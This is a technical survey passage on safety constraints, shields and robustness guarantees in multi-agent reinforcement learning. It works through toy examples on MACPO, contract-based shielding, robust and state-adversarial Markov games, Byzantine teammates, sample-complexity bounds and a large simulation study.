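Another way to respect a limit is to start from a safe policy and change it only a little at a time. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced an algorithm of the same name, MACPO, that does this. In each round, the agents update one at a time in a random order. Each agent looks for a policy that improves the team's reward, given the changes earlier agents have already made. The new policy must keep the agent's own predicted costs within their limits. It must also lie in a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the old policy, whose size depends on how much room the teammates have left under their limits.

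Taking turns matters because agents that judge their changes separately can misjudge the total gain. MACPO measures an action by its advantage, which is how much better it does than the current policy's average. Suppose each robot tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go fast, and they earn an average reward of 2.75. If robot 1 switches to always going fast, the average rises to 3, an advantage of 0.25. If robot 2 then does the same, the reward rises from 3 to 4, an advantage of 1. The two advantages add up to 1.25, which is the gain from 2.75 to 4. If each robot had instead assumed that the other would keep tossing its coin, each would have predicted a gain of 0.25, for a total of only 0.5.

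For costs, Gu and colleagues use a bound of this form:

new cost ≤ old cost + predicted effect of the agent's own change + ν × (sum of all agents' policy changes)

Each policy change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, in the state where it is largest. The multiplier is ν = 4γA/(1 − γ)², where A is the size of the largest cost advantage. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, ν is 39,600. At these values, if an agent has 0.1 of room left under its limit, its teammates' changes can total at most about 0.0000025.

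Gu and colleagues use this bound and a similar one for reward to derive their main theorem: the team's expected reward never falls from one update to the next, and every agent's expected costs stay within their limits at every update. The theorem assumes that all agents share one reward and see the full state, that the algorithm uses exact advantages, and that the starting policy is already safe. It also requires each agent's immediate cost to depend only on the state and that agent's own action. This excludes the two-robot game as it stands, because its cost depends on both robots' choices in the same step.

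A designer could try to avoid that condition by recording "both in the fast lane" as a new state and assigning its cost one step later. Gu and colleagues explicitly allow agents to affect one another's later costs in this way. But the constraint half of the theorem has a gap in this case. Suppose only robot 2 can open a gate, and opening it causes an accident at the next step, with a cost of one unit to robot 1. All of robot 1's actions have the same expected cost, so its advantages, the multiplier ν and the predicted effect of its own policy change are all zero. According to the bound, robot 1's expected cost cannot rise. Yet that cost doubles if robot 2 opens the gate on 20% of runs instead of 10%.

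The bound estimates an agent's cost from that agent's own change and includes the other agents' changes only as a tiny correction. It holds if each agent's present and future costs depend only on its own conduct. The fault could be repaired by having each agent also predict how its change affects its teammates' costs. But the theorem as published doesn't cover the dangers that agents create for one another, which are the main reason to want a multi-agent guarantee.

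The practical version of MACPO departs further from the theorem. It limits the average policy change over sampled states, because checking every state is impractical. It uses linear approximations of the reward and cost functions and a quadratic approximation of the divergence. Neural networks estimate the advantages from samples, and the agents act on their own observations. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that an update can therefore break a limit, in which case MACPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. They also offer a simpler Lagrangian variant. In their simulated robot tasks, both methods started from unsafe policies and soon met the limits. This experimental result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it requires a safe starting policy.

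### Where the agents end up

A guarantee that reward never falls does not establish where the agents will stop. For constrained potential games, Alatur and colleagues proved that their algorithm stops at an approximate Nash equilibrium. In these games, which include cooperative games, a single function tracks what any agent gains by changing its own policy. The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the constraints. In each round, every agent calculates how much it could gain within the constraints if the others kept their policies, and only the agent with the largest gain changes its policy. The algorithm stops when no agent can gain more than a small amount. Changing one agent's policy at a time avoids the duality gap because, with the other policies fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem that can be solved with Lagrange multipliers.

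Agents that don't know the game in advance have to learn from samples. If they have a simulator that they can query at any state and action, the upper bound on the number of samples they need grows in proportion to H⁸/ε³, where H is the length of an episode and ε is the permitted error. If they have no simulator and must also stay safe while exploring, the bound grows as H¹⁰/ε⁵. Halving the error then multiplies the bound by 32 instead of 8, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by about 1,000 instead of 256. Fewer may be enough in practice, but these bounds suggest that provably safe exploration requires many samples.

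The equilibrium may also be mediocre. Suppose the two robots start by tossing separate coins. Robot 2 then goes fast half the time, so robot 1 gains by going fast, and it can do so every time within the limit. The cost is now exactly 1/2. Robot 2 would gain by going fast more often but cannot without breaking the limit, and robot 1 would lose by slowing down. So the algorithm stops at a reward of 3 instead of 3.09, with robot 1 always in the fast lane and robot 2 there half the time. A policy like this, in which no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour within the shared constraints, is called a generalised Nash equilibrium.

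Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, proved convergence to such an equilibrium under a constraint much stricter than a limit on an average. Their agents must satisfy h(x) ≥ 0 in every state x they visit, where h might be the distance to an obstacle minus a required margin.

Strict constraints raise the question of feasibility. A car that is three metres from a wall and moving fast hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can stop it in time. Li and Azizan therefore look for a controlled invariant set, a set of states from which the agents can stay safe indefinitely. They find it with a safety value, which for a given joint policy is

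V(x) = the lowest value of γₕᵗ⁺¹ h(xₜ) over all future steps t

where γₕ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the car's margin is 3 now, 1 at the next step and −2 at the one after, where it stays. With γₕ = 0.9, the discounted margins begin 2.7, 0.81 and −1.46, and the lowest is −1.46. Because this is negative, the present state is outside the safe set even though its margin is comfortable. The discount shrinks the numbers but never changes their sign, so it doesn't hide distant accidents in the way that a discounted cost total can.

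Each agent learns one policy for finding the safe set and another for the task, and the agents improve both in turn. Inside the set, the task policy maximises reward using only actions that keep the team there, while outside it the aim is to reduce violations. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions and deterministic dynamics, meaning each joint action has one outcome.

The method finds a safe set that no agent can enlarge by changing its plan alone, though several agents changing together might. Suppose two robots are carrying a long plank towards a pillar, and both plan to pass on the left, where the way is blocked further on. If only one switches to the right, the plank hits the pillar, so the method may leave this state out of the safe set even though it would be safe if both switched. Li and Azizan also built a deep-learning version for larger problems, which they report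 reduces violations compared with earlier methods. This is a weaker result than the theorem, which guarantees no violations within the safe set.

### Central and factored shields

A shield restricts what a policy can do, both during training and afterwards, but is not designed to improve it. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes the usual construction. The designer first writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the runner is always able to get back". Software then turns the rule into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks events and enters a bad state once the rule is irrecoverably broken.

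The software then combines the automaton with a model of the environment. It removes every bad state, then every state in which no joint action is certain to avoid the removed states. Each removal can leave other states without a safe joint action, so the software repeats the second step until there are no more states to remove. If the starting state remains, a shield exists. At each step, the shield permits only joint actions whose every possible outcome is a remaining state. By induction, the team never leaves the remaining states, so the rule holds on every run.

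A central shield checks all the agents' actions together against a safety rule. Suppose two robots must never be in the fast lane together. The shield permits every pair of choices except (fast, fast), so it blocks no safe combination. But it must receive both choices before either robot moves, and a deployed team may lack the communication link to send them.

A factored shield gives each agent its own list of permitted actions, and every combination of listed actions has to be safe. The simplest approach permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other agents do. Going fast is dangerous if the other robot also goes fast, so both robots must go slow. With the original rewards, the team loses no reward, because (slow, slow) is the best safe pair anyway. But if an urgent delivery on robot 1's street made (fast, slow) worth 5, the shield would rule out the best safe pair and leave the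 team with 3.

Adalat and colleagues describe an earlier method by Melcer and colleagues that recovers some of the lost options. It starts from one safe joint action and adds actions to each agent's list as long as all combinations remain safe. In the robot example, it could let robot 1 choose freely while robot 2 stays slow, or the reverse. But no pair of lists can keep all three safe combinations, because lists that allow (fast, slow) and (slow, fast) also allow the unsafe (fast, fast).

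### Contracts between agents

The contract-based version adds the missing coordination by giving each agent an explicit obligation, such as "robot 2 always stays slow", that the others may rely on. Robot 1's list can then include the fast lane again, which makes (fast, slow) available without any communication during the run.

Promises between agents can be circular. If robot 1 can keep its promise only if robot 2 does, and robot 2 only if robot 1 does, then perhaps neither will. An earlier method by Brorholt and colleagues avoided this by ordering the agents and letting each rely only on those before it. Adalat and colleagues allow circular promises but check the whole set together. A contract passes if the promises together imply the team's safety rule and the starting state survives a removal process like the one for a central shield. Here, a state survives only if each agent can be given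 its own list of allowed actions such that every combination keeps all the promises and leads to another surviving state. Circular promises are then safe because they all hold at the start and no permitted step can break one.

In one of Adalat and colleagues' test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An ordinary factored shield has to allow for a holder walking off at any moment, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. Under the contract, the holders must stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through. For the rules that Adalat and colleagues chose, three of their six environments had no ordinary factored shield.

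Several contracts may pass the check, and some allow higher rewards than others. The software therefore builds a library of approved contracts before training. During training, a selection algorithm tries them out and more often chooses those under which the team has recently earned more. The agents remain safe while it does so because they change contracts only between episodes and every contract in the library has passed the check.

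The guarantee about reward is much weaker. Adalat and colleagues prove that the team can achieve the best safe reward if the library contains a contract that permits a best safe policy. This is close to true by definition, and they note that the selection algorithm may not settle on that contract. Finding a suitable contract is also hard, since three agents with 20 possible obligations each give 8,000 combinations to check. The combined model grows quickly too, reaching about 59 million states for an environment with 1,000 states and ten agents that each have a three-state automaton. Each agent must also be able to work out its current list from its own observations, which limits the method when agents see little.

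### Barrier functions

Shields of this kind need a finite model, but robots move continuously, so control engineers often use a control barrier function instead. It assigns a positive number to safe states and a negative one to unsafe states, and a controller permits only actions that keep the number from falling too fast. One version requires each new value to be at least, say, 80% of the last. A robot 10 metres from a wall must then be at least 8 metres away after one step and 6.4 metres after two, so the distance can shrink but never reach zero. The controller usually makes the smallest correction to the learned action that satisfies the condition.

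The guarantee holds only if the equation of motion is accurate and the brakes are strong enough to meet the condition in every state where it applies. With several robots, the margin between any two also depends on what both of them do, so they must either share a calculation or agree on how much each will give way. Gu and colleagues note that such methods rely on particular assumptions about the states and dynamics, and consider the methods specific to robotics.

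### What each guarantee depends on

| Method | What the proof covers | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO, ideal version (Gu and colleagues) | Reward never falls and expected costs stay within limits, if no agent's costs depend on the others' conduct | Exact advantages in every state; a safe starting policy |
| One-agent-at-a-time search (Alatur and colleagues) | An approximate Nash equilibrium within expected-cost limits | The full game, or a very large number of samples; a safe starting policy |
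| Safe-set method (Li and Azizan) | A generalised Nash equilibrium that is safe at every step inside the set | The single outcome of every joint action; which states are unsafe |
| Central or contract-based shield | The rule holds on every run | Every possible outcome of every joint action, in a finite model |
| Control barrier function | The system stays in its safe region | The equations of motion; the limits of brakes and motors |

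The first two methods in the table limit an expectation, which can permit a lot of harm. If the limit is 0.01 collisions per trip, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day can average 100 collisions a day and stay within it. The limit does cap the chance of a collision on any one trip at 1%, if the constraint counts collisions without discounting. To cap that chance at one in a million, an operator has to lower the limit to match, and estimating whether a policy meets it would take millions of trips.

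A shield rules out violations altogether if its model includes every possible outcome. The model doesn't have to include how likely each outcome is, so errors in the probabilities are harmless. But suppose the two robots' shield permits (fast, slow) and its model leaves out the one-in-ten steering fault. The robots will then be in the fast lane together on 10% of the runs in which they use that pair, even though both always obey the shield.

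Adding the fault to the model doesn't restore the guarantee. Even if both robots choose the slow lane, both can have the fault at once. If the faults are independent, this happens on one run in a hundred. No joint action is certain to be safe, so no shield for this rule exists. An expected-cost limit of 1/2 would still be easy to meet, since staying in the slow lane has an expected cost of only 0.01.

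## What has been proved about robustness

The two robots' shield failed because its model left out the steering fault. Robust methods assume that the model is wrong somewhere, and the designer specifies how wrong it could be by choosing an uncertainty set. In 2011, Kardeş and colleagues introduced robust Markov games in operations research, scoring each agent by its worst result over that set. Zhang, Sun and colleagues brought these games into multi-agent learning in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2020), starting from autonomous car racing, where policies trained in simulation often do badly in practice.

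### The worst-case backup

Zhang and colleagues treat the uncertainty as an extra player, "nature", who always picks the model that hurts a given agent most. An agent's worst-case value then obeys a Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that could come next. For a given pair of actions, one step of this calculation, known as a backup, is

worst-case value = reward now + γ × lowest expected value of the next state, over all models in the set

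Suppose the two robots make one run after another. After each run the road is either clear, which is worth 10 to the team from then on, or blocked, which is worth 0. The designer has two candidate models. In model A, other vehicles crowd the slow lane. In model B, the floor is wet, which makes the fast lane risky. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Both robots go | Reward now | Chance of a clear road (A) | Chance of a clear road (B) | Value under A | Value under B |
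|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| fast | 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 12.1 | 8.5 |

The first value, for example, is 3 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 8.4. In the worst case, going slow is worth 8.4 and going fast is worth 8.5, so a pair that must commit to one should go fast. The algorithm then uses the resulting value in the backup for the previous step.

Whether the robots can do better by tossing a shared coin depends on how the model can vary. If the same model must apply to every joint action in a state, an even toss earns 10.25 under A and 9.8 under B, so it guarantees 9.8. Going fast with probability 3/7 guarantees almost 10. Zhang and colleagues use uncertainty sets of this kind, called s-rectangular, in which the model can vary only between states. Most later work uses (s, a)-rectangular sets, in which the model can also vary between joint actions. The worst case is then model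 A when the robots go slow and model B when they go fast. The even toss now guarantees only 8.45, and the robots gain nothing by randomising.

Rectangularity makes the problem tractable, because software can find the worst case one step at a time, working back from the end. *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) uses this backward induction to prove a robust Bellman equation for games with several players. Without rectangularity, even a robust problem with one agent can be NP-hard, as Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*. But real faults are often linked, and a rectangular set cannot represent those links. A wet floor, for example, is wet in every state, whatever the robots do. The set therefore includes combinations that could never happen, and the robots give up reward to guard against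 them.

### Robust Nash equilibrium

Small errors in a model can matter more in games than in single-agent problems, because each agent's best choice depends on what the others choose. Shi and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (2024), illustrate this with a game in which a fisherman decides whether to fish illegally and an enforcement agency whether to patrol. In the robust version, one model parameter may differ from its expected value by up to 0.005. They warn that an equilibrium learned in a simulator can lead to a catastrophic drop in payoff for one or all agents when the real environment is only slightly different.

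In a robust Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its worst-case return by changing only its own policy. Zhang and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the uncertainty sets are compact (roughly, bounded and including their edges).

Learning such an equilibrium is much harder than proving that it exists. Zhang and colleagues give a version of Q-learning that converges under certain conditions, but they say that these do not hold for robust games in general and describe the result as a proof of concept. The algorithm also has to compute an equilibrium from all the agents' value estimates at every update. According to Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, *Roping in Uncertainty* proves that computing a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so an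 efficient method is very unlikely to exist. The problem is PPAD-hard even for two players with directly opposed interests when only the rewards are uncertain. Such a game is easy to solve without uncertainty because one player's loss is exactly the other's gain, but when the rewards are uncertain, each player guards against a different set of rewards, so their worst-case rewards no longer add up to zero.

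Much of the theory therefore concerns a weaker solution, the robust coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a joint action at random and tells each agent its part, and no agent can raise its worst-case return by ignoring the mediator. The shared coin that makes both robots go slow or both go fast is such a mediator.

### When agents see the wrong state

In the games above, the agents always know which state they are in. If a sensor is faulty or hacked, the policy has to respond to the reported state instead. When the sensor reports "state 1" in both state 1 and state 2, the agent responds the same way in both, so the designer can't choose the best action for each true state separately.

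Ordinary models of noisy sensors don't cover this case because an adversary can adapt to the agents. If a sensor swapped the two states every time, the agents could learn to read it backwards, but an adversary would then mislead them by reporting the truth. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a state-adversarial Markov game, in which each agent has an adversary that knows the true state and chooses what the agent sees from a permitted set. All agents share one reward.

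Their main example has two agents, two actions and two states. In state 1 the team earns 1 if the agents choose the same action, and in state 2 it earns 1 if they choose different ones. Choosing the same action moves the game to the other state, while choosing different actions keeps it in the current state. The adversaries may report either state. With a discount factor of 0.99, a team that earns 1 at every step has a value of 100.

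| Joint policy | Worst case from state 1 | Worst case from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same action in state 1, different in state 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always different | 0 | 100 |
| Always the same | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Each agent tosses a fair coin | 50 | 50 |

The first policy is optimal when the reports are true but earns nothing when the adversaries swap them. No policy is best from both states, because to guarantee 100 from state 2, the agents must choose different actions on every report they might receive there, including "state 1". They then earn nothing when they really are in state 1.

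Han and colleagues also state that a robust Nash equilibrium need not exist in these games, and *RoMFAC* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for a similar model. However, Han and colleagues' counterexample does not work. It changes the movement rule in state 1 so that an equilibrium for that state supposedly requires the agents always to match, while one for state 2 requires them never to match. This overlooks the policy in which each agent tosses a fair coin. If one agent does so, the other matches it half the time regardless of which action it chooses or what the adversaries report, so nobody can gain by changing strategy.

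A simpler game does prove the theorem. A robot stands at a junction where only the left road is open in state 1 and only the right road is open in state 2. Each correct turn earns 1, the state never changes, and an adversary may report either state to the robot. If the adversary's way of reporting is fixed, the robot can earn the full reward from state 1 by always turning left, or from state 2 by always turning right. In an equilibrium that holds from both states, it would therefore have to earn the full reward from each. The adversary must also be unable to reduce that reward, so the robot would have to turn left in state 1 and right in state 2, whatever the adversary reports. It cannot do both, because the reports can be the same in both states. Adding a second robot whose actions have no effect makes this a two-agent game.

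The junction also contradicts a theorem by an overlapping group. He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, state that an equilibrium holding from every state exists under five conditions:

- the rewards are bounded
- the sets of states and actions are finite
- rewards and transition probabilities do not change over time
- in each state, the adversary's actions match the possible reports one to one
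- all agents share one reward

The junction game meets all five conditions and has no such equilibrium, so the theorem cannot be right as stated. The proof probably fails where it goes from an equilibrium in each state to a single policy for all states. Han et al. explain that this step works in ordinary Markov games but can fail when the agents act on false reports. He et al. extend their theorem to policies that remember recent reports, but memory doesn't help at the junction because the adversary can send the same sequence of reports in both states.

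As a replacement, Han and colleagues propose the robust agent policy, which maximises the worst-case value averaged over the game's possible starting states. They prove that one always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. The average depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If their game always starts in state 2, "always different" is the best robust policy, with a value of 100, although it would earn nothing if an operator restarted the team in state 1. If both starts are equally likely, "always different", "always the same" and the coin tosses all average 50, so the criterion ranks a policy that fails completely from one start equal to a policy that does moderately well from both.

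### Teammates that may be faulty

Sometimes the unreliable part of the system is another agent. In a Byzantine failure, a term from distributed computing, the failed component may do anything, and its identity is unknown to the rest of the system. Some earlier methods treat every teammate as a possible enemy, but agents cannot cooperate if they trust none of their teammates. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue that this approach is far too cautious because an attacker is unlikely to control every agent.

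In the model of Li, Guo and colleagues, each agent has a hidden type for the whole episode, either cooperative or adversarial. An adversary replaces the actions of any adversarial agent and tries to minimise the team's reward. The agents know the prior probability of each combination of types but not the actual combination. The researchers compare two solutions. In an ex ante equilibrium, the agents choose a policy that does best on average over the prior. In an ex interim equilibrium, they use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about one another's types as they watch one another, and act on those beliefs.

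Suppose robot 1 assigns a 10% probability to robot 2 having been hacked. A sound robot 2 takes the fast lane half the time, and a hacked one always takes it. If robot 2 takes the fast lane three times in a row, the probability of a hack rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/8), or about 47%, and after five times it is about 78%. If robot 2 takes the slow lane even once, the probability falls to zero. Robot 1 can therefore cooperate fully with a partner that has proved sound and stay out of the fast lane when a hack looks likely, whereas an ex ante policy has to compromise between the two cases.

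Li, Guo and colleagues proved that both kinds of equilibrium exist in finite games if the agents can randomise. They also proved that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one against the worst adversary. The proof relies on the agents' beliefs settling on the true types, which requires the types to behave differently. If a hacked robot drives normally until the one run that matters, its partner cannot learn beforehand that it is hacked. The result also does not cover the early steps, when an agent may still distrust a sound partner.

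The experiments and the training method assume that each episode has one attacker, which stays the same throughout. Li, Guo and colleagues describe several attackers, or attacks that come and go, as straightforward extensions. The model may extend easily, but the number of possible combinations of attackers grows quickly. With ten agents, there are 11 combinations if at most one agent is hostile and 1,024 if any number may be.

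### The curse of multiagency

Even when a robust equilibrium exists, the agents may need far too much data to find it. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so an algorithm that has to sample each one in every state soon becomes impractical. Researchers call this the curse of multiagency.

For ordinary Markov games, algorithms that learn a coarse correlated equilibrium avoid the curse of multiagency. Each agent learns about its own actions and treats the others' behaviour as part of the environment, so the data needed grows with the size of the individual action sets rather than the number of joint actions. This approach is hard to extend to worst-case values because the worst case of an average is generally not the average of the worst cases.

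Wang gives an example with two possible next states, worth 0 and 1. Nature may move up to half of the probability from one state to the other, which is a total-variation set of radius 1/2. A teammate chooses with equal probability between two actions, one leading to each state. If the action leads to the first state, the worst-case value is 0. If it leads to the second, nature moves half of the probability to the first state, and the worst-case value is 1/2. The average is 1/4. But an agent that ignored its teammate's actions would see each state half the time, and nature could then move all of the good state's probability to the bad state, for a worst-case value of 0. For the same reason, no estimate of the worst-case value based on a single observed outcome is correct on average, although the ordinary algorithms depend on such an estimate.

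The bounds below assume a generative model, a simulator that the learner can query at any state and joint action. All are for a robust coarse correlated equilibrium and omit constants and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, H the number of steps in an episode, Aᵢ the number of actions open to agent i, A* the largest Aᵢ, and ε the permitted error. D is the smaller of H and 1/σ, where σ is the size of the uncertainty set, or of the smallest set if the agents' sets differ. Jiao and Li's (2024) bound comes from *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, and Gai and Shi's (2026) from *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*. The second row comes from another 2024 paper by Shi and colleagues.

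| Source | Uncertainty set | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Total variation, for each joint action | S H³ D × (product of all Aᵢ) / ε² |
| Shi and colleagues, second paper | Total variation, around the average over the others' actions | S H⁶ D × (sum of all Aᵢ) / ε⁴ |
| Jiao and Li | Contamination, for each joint action | S H³ D × (sum of all Aᵢ) / ε² |
| Gai and Shi | As in the second row, with a linear model of d features | H⁹ d³ / ε⁴ |
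| Wang | Total variation, for each joint action | S A* H⁵ D⁴ / ε⁴ |

Only the first bound contains the product of the action-set sizes; the next three avoid it by changing the uncertainty set. In the second paper by Shi and colleagues, the disturbance applies to the average outcome over the other agents' actions, so Wang's example has a value of 0 by definition. In a contamination set, the environment follows the expected model with probability 1 − σ and behaves in the worst possible way with probability σ. This worst case averages correctly, but it describes a rarer kind of error, an occasional complete breakdown. Jiao and Li also proved a lower bound that matches their upper bound when the number of agents is fixed, so the question is largely settled for contamination sets. In games between two players with opposed interests, their algorithm finds a robust Nash equilibrium with the same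 amount of data.

Gai and Shi extend the second approach to very large or infinite state spaces. They assume that known features of a state and an agent's own action predict average rewards and transitions linearly. The bound no longer depends on the number of states, but it grows with the cube of the number of features, d. If the features list every combination of state and action, d is S × A*, and the bound is worse than the earlier ones for small problems.

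Wang removed the product without changing the standard set. The algorithm works backwards through the episode, and at each state the agents repeatedly play a one-step game. In each round, the algorithm queries the simulator n times for the joint action the agents chose, and every agent computes its worst-case value from that batch. The average error of this estimate is at most the range of possible values divided by 2√n, regardless of the number of states. For example, with values between 0 and 10 and batches of 100, it is at most 0.5.

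However, Wang's bound depends more steeply on accuracy. Halving ε multiplies it by 16, compared with 4 for the first bound in the table. For ten-step episodes with ten actions per agent, an uncertainty radius of 0.1 and an error of 1 out of a possible total reward of 10, the two bounds are equal for six agents, and Wang's is lower for seven or more. For ten agents, Wang's bound is about 10 billion samples per state, compared with about 100 trillion for the first bound. These are upper bounds and practice may need far fewer samples, but collecting either number would be unrealistic.

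### Learning without a simulator

A team that learns in the real world gathers data under normal conditions, but its score depends on the worst conditions in the set. Farhat and colleagues constructed a game in which the worst case leads to states that never occur in normal operation. No algorithm can learn how to act in those states, so in the worst case the team's total shortfall, or regret, grows in proportion to the number of episodes. When this problem is absent, their algorithm's regret grows only as the square root of the number of episodes, but the bound still depends on the number of joint actions. They also proved that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Wang notes that the proof concerns Nash equilibria, for which exponential growth is expected even without uncertainty, so better results may still be possible for correlated equilibria.

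Gai and Shi avoid dependence on the number of joint actions in an online setting where the agents can train in disturbed versions of the environment. This suits a test track where engineers can wet the floor, but not a fleet already in service. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) uses data from normal operation only. Its regret bound replaces the numbers of states and joint actions with a coefficient that measures how well small errors on past data predict small errors under new policies and worst-case conditions. The bound requires that disturbances never lead to states that are impossible in normal operation, and it is useful only where the coefficient is small. For the standard set, it remains open whether a team can learn a robust correlated equilibrium online without either this kind of structure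 or a number of episodes that grows with the number of joint actions.

### Outside the uncertainty set

All these guarantees apply only if the real environment lies within the chosen set. Farhat and colleagues suggest that robust training also helps somewhat outside that set, by making policies less sensitive to change, but no theorem here quantifies this benefit. The guarantees also cover only reward, so a robust team may still exceed a limit on safety cost.

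A designer could respond by making the set larger, but the team then earns less whenever the feared conditions don't occur. In the example with the crowded lane and the wet floor, the coin that guarantees almost 10 also earns almost 10 when model A is correct, although going fast every time would have earned 12.1. With a very large set, the policy can stop being sensible. In a contamination set with σ = 1, the next state is the worst one whatever the agents do, so they have no reason to think ahead and take the largest immediate reward. D also gets smaller as σ grows, because nature controls more of what happens and there is less to learn about the environment.

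Most of the learning guarantees are for tabular methods, which store a separate entry for every state and action, or for linear models. The tabular algorithm of He and colleagues stores each agent's value for every combination of state, joint action and joint disturbance. With 1,000 states and three agents, each with five actions and an adversary with five options, it needs about 47 million entries. The proof that the algorithm converges assumes that it tries every combination infinitely often.

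For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and He and colleagues switch to neural networks. Han and colleagues train one network to act for each agent and another to disturb the agent's observations, improving both in small steps. Their existence theorem concerns the best policy against the strongest possible adversary. The trained adversary may be much weaker, in which case the policy has learned to withstand only the disturbances that this adversary produced.

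## Training experiments in simulation

Few robustness proofs apply to neural networks, so researchers study teams of these networks mainly by training them in simulators. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025) is an unusually large example, which used about 230,000 GPU hours.

### 82,620 experiments

Li and colleagues trained teams on 18 tasks in four environments, using the algorithms MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. HAPPO is a relative of MAPPO in which the agents update one at a time.

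| Environment | Tasks | What the agents control |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | Two hands that stack blocks, swing a cup or catch objects |
| Quadrotors | 6 | Drones that fly in formation, avoid obstacles or pass through another group |
| Traffic | 3 | Signals on a five-by-five grid of junctions, or the speeds of cars in a line |
| Voltage | 3 | Between 6 and 38 solar inverters that keep a power network's voltage within limits |

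All four of these environments are simulators, although Li and colleagues call them real-world. The hands and drones imitate existing machines, and the power networks use public data. The traffic tasks, a synthetic grid and two tasks with lines of cars, are more artificial. The researchers left out a task that models the junctions of Monaco because its agents differ in what they can observe and do.

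The researchers began with default training settings and changed one at a time, which gave 34 versions. They trained each version on each of 18 tasks with five random seeds (a seed fixes the chance events in a run), producing 3,060 models. Each model then went through 27 tests: one under normal conditions, 13 with a disturbance present, and 13 of resilience, which start from the state a disturbance has left behind. The 82,620 "experiments" are therefore tests, with 27 run on each model.

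Training included none of the 13 disturbances. Six distort the agents' observations, six distort their actions, and one varies the environment itself, for example the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity. The two groups of six each include random noise, an attack that picks the most damaging change at each step, and an attack trained by another learning algorithm to do lasting damage. Each of these has a weak form that affects every agent and a stronger form that affects only one.

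### Mild and severe disturbances

Teams that cooperated well under normal conditions also tended to do well under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as disturbances lowered the teams' rewards further. An operator who picks the team with the best normal score will therefore probably choose well if the sensors are slightly noisy, but that score is a weak predictor of performance under a serious attack. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because a disturbance that barely changes anything leaves every team with nearly its normal score, so the rankings with and without the disturbance have to agree.

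Robustness to one kind of disturbance also did not reliably predict robustness to another. A team that coped well with disturbed actions might still fail when its observations or environment changed. Li and colleagues' statistical test shows that correlations between kinds are lower than correlations within a kind, which does not quite support their description of the three kinds as uncorrelated. They point to the same problem in the Byzantine-robust method of Li, Guo and colleagues, whose agents trained against disturbed actions but remained vulnerable to disturbed observations.

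Li and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the number of agents affected. Teams that withstood a disturbance to every agent could fail when only one was disturbed. The evidence here is weaker because the single-agent disturbances were also stronger, with a strength of 0.2 in most tests compared with 0.1 for the whole team. The difference in results could come from the strength, the number of agents, or both.

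No algorithm was best overall. MADDPG performed better when actions were disturbed, probably because it adds noise to its own actions throughout training and so learns under similar conditions. MAPPO and HAPPO performed better when observations were disturbed. Li and colleagues attribute this to the centralised critic in these two algorithms, but MADDPG has one too, so the critic can't alone explain the difference.

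The environmental disturbances are harder to interpret. Some of the ranges that Li and colleagues list change physical conditions, while others change the scoring, such as the reward term for drone collisions or the weight on rotating an object correctly. When the scoring changes, a team's score can fall even if its behaviour stays the same. The study covers only policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, and leaves out value-based methods such as QMIX.

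### The effect of training settings

In 9 of the 18 tasks, the choice of settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm. Letting the critic learn faster than the actor generally helped, so that the critic's evaluations kept up with the changing policy. Leaky ReLU also generally helped. It is a function inside the network that passes on a weak signal where the more common ReLU passes on none.

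Two standard techniques did harm on average: generalised advantage estimation, which uses the critic's predictions to smooth out estimates of how good an action was, and PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets. But when Li and colleagues turned off generalised advantage estimation in a task where six agents control a simulated running robot, the reward fell from 19,273 to 6,629. They suspect that the technique works there because the rewards are frequent and predictable.

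Using the best settings for each task improved cooperation by an average of 52.6%, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%, without a new algorithm. Li and colleagues measure each setting's effect as a percentage of the improvement that default training made over an untrained team. If an untrained team scores 10 and a default one 20, a setting that brings the score to 25 counts as a 50% improvement. The percentages can become very large where default training achieved little, and in one case a single setting changed robustness by 1,123%. The researchers capped extreme values before averaging.

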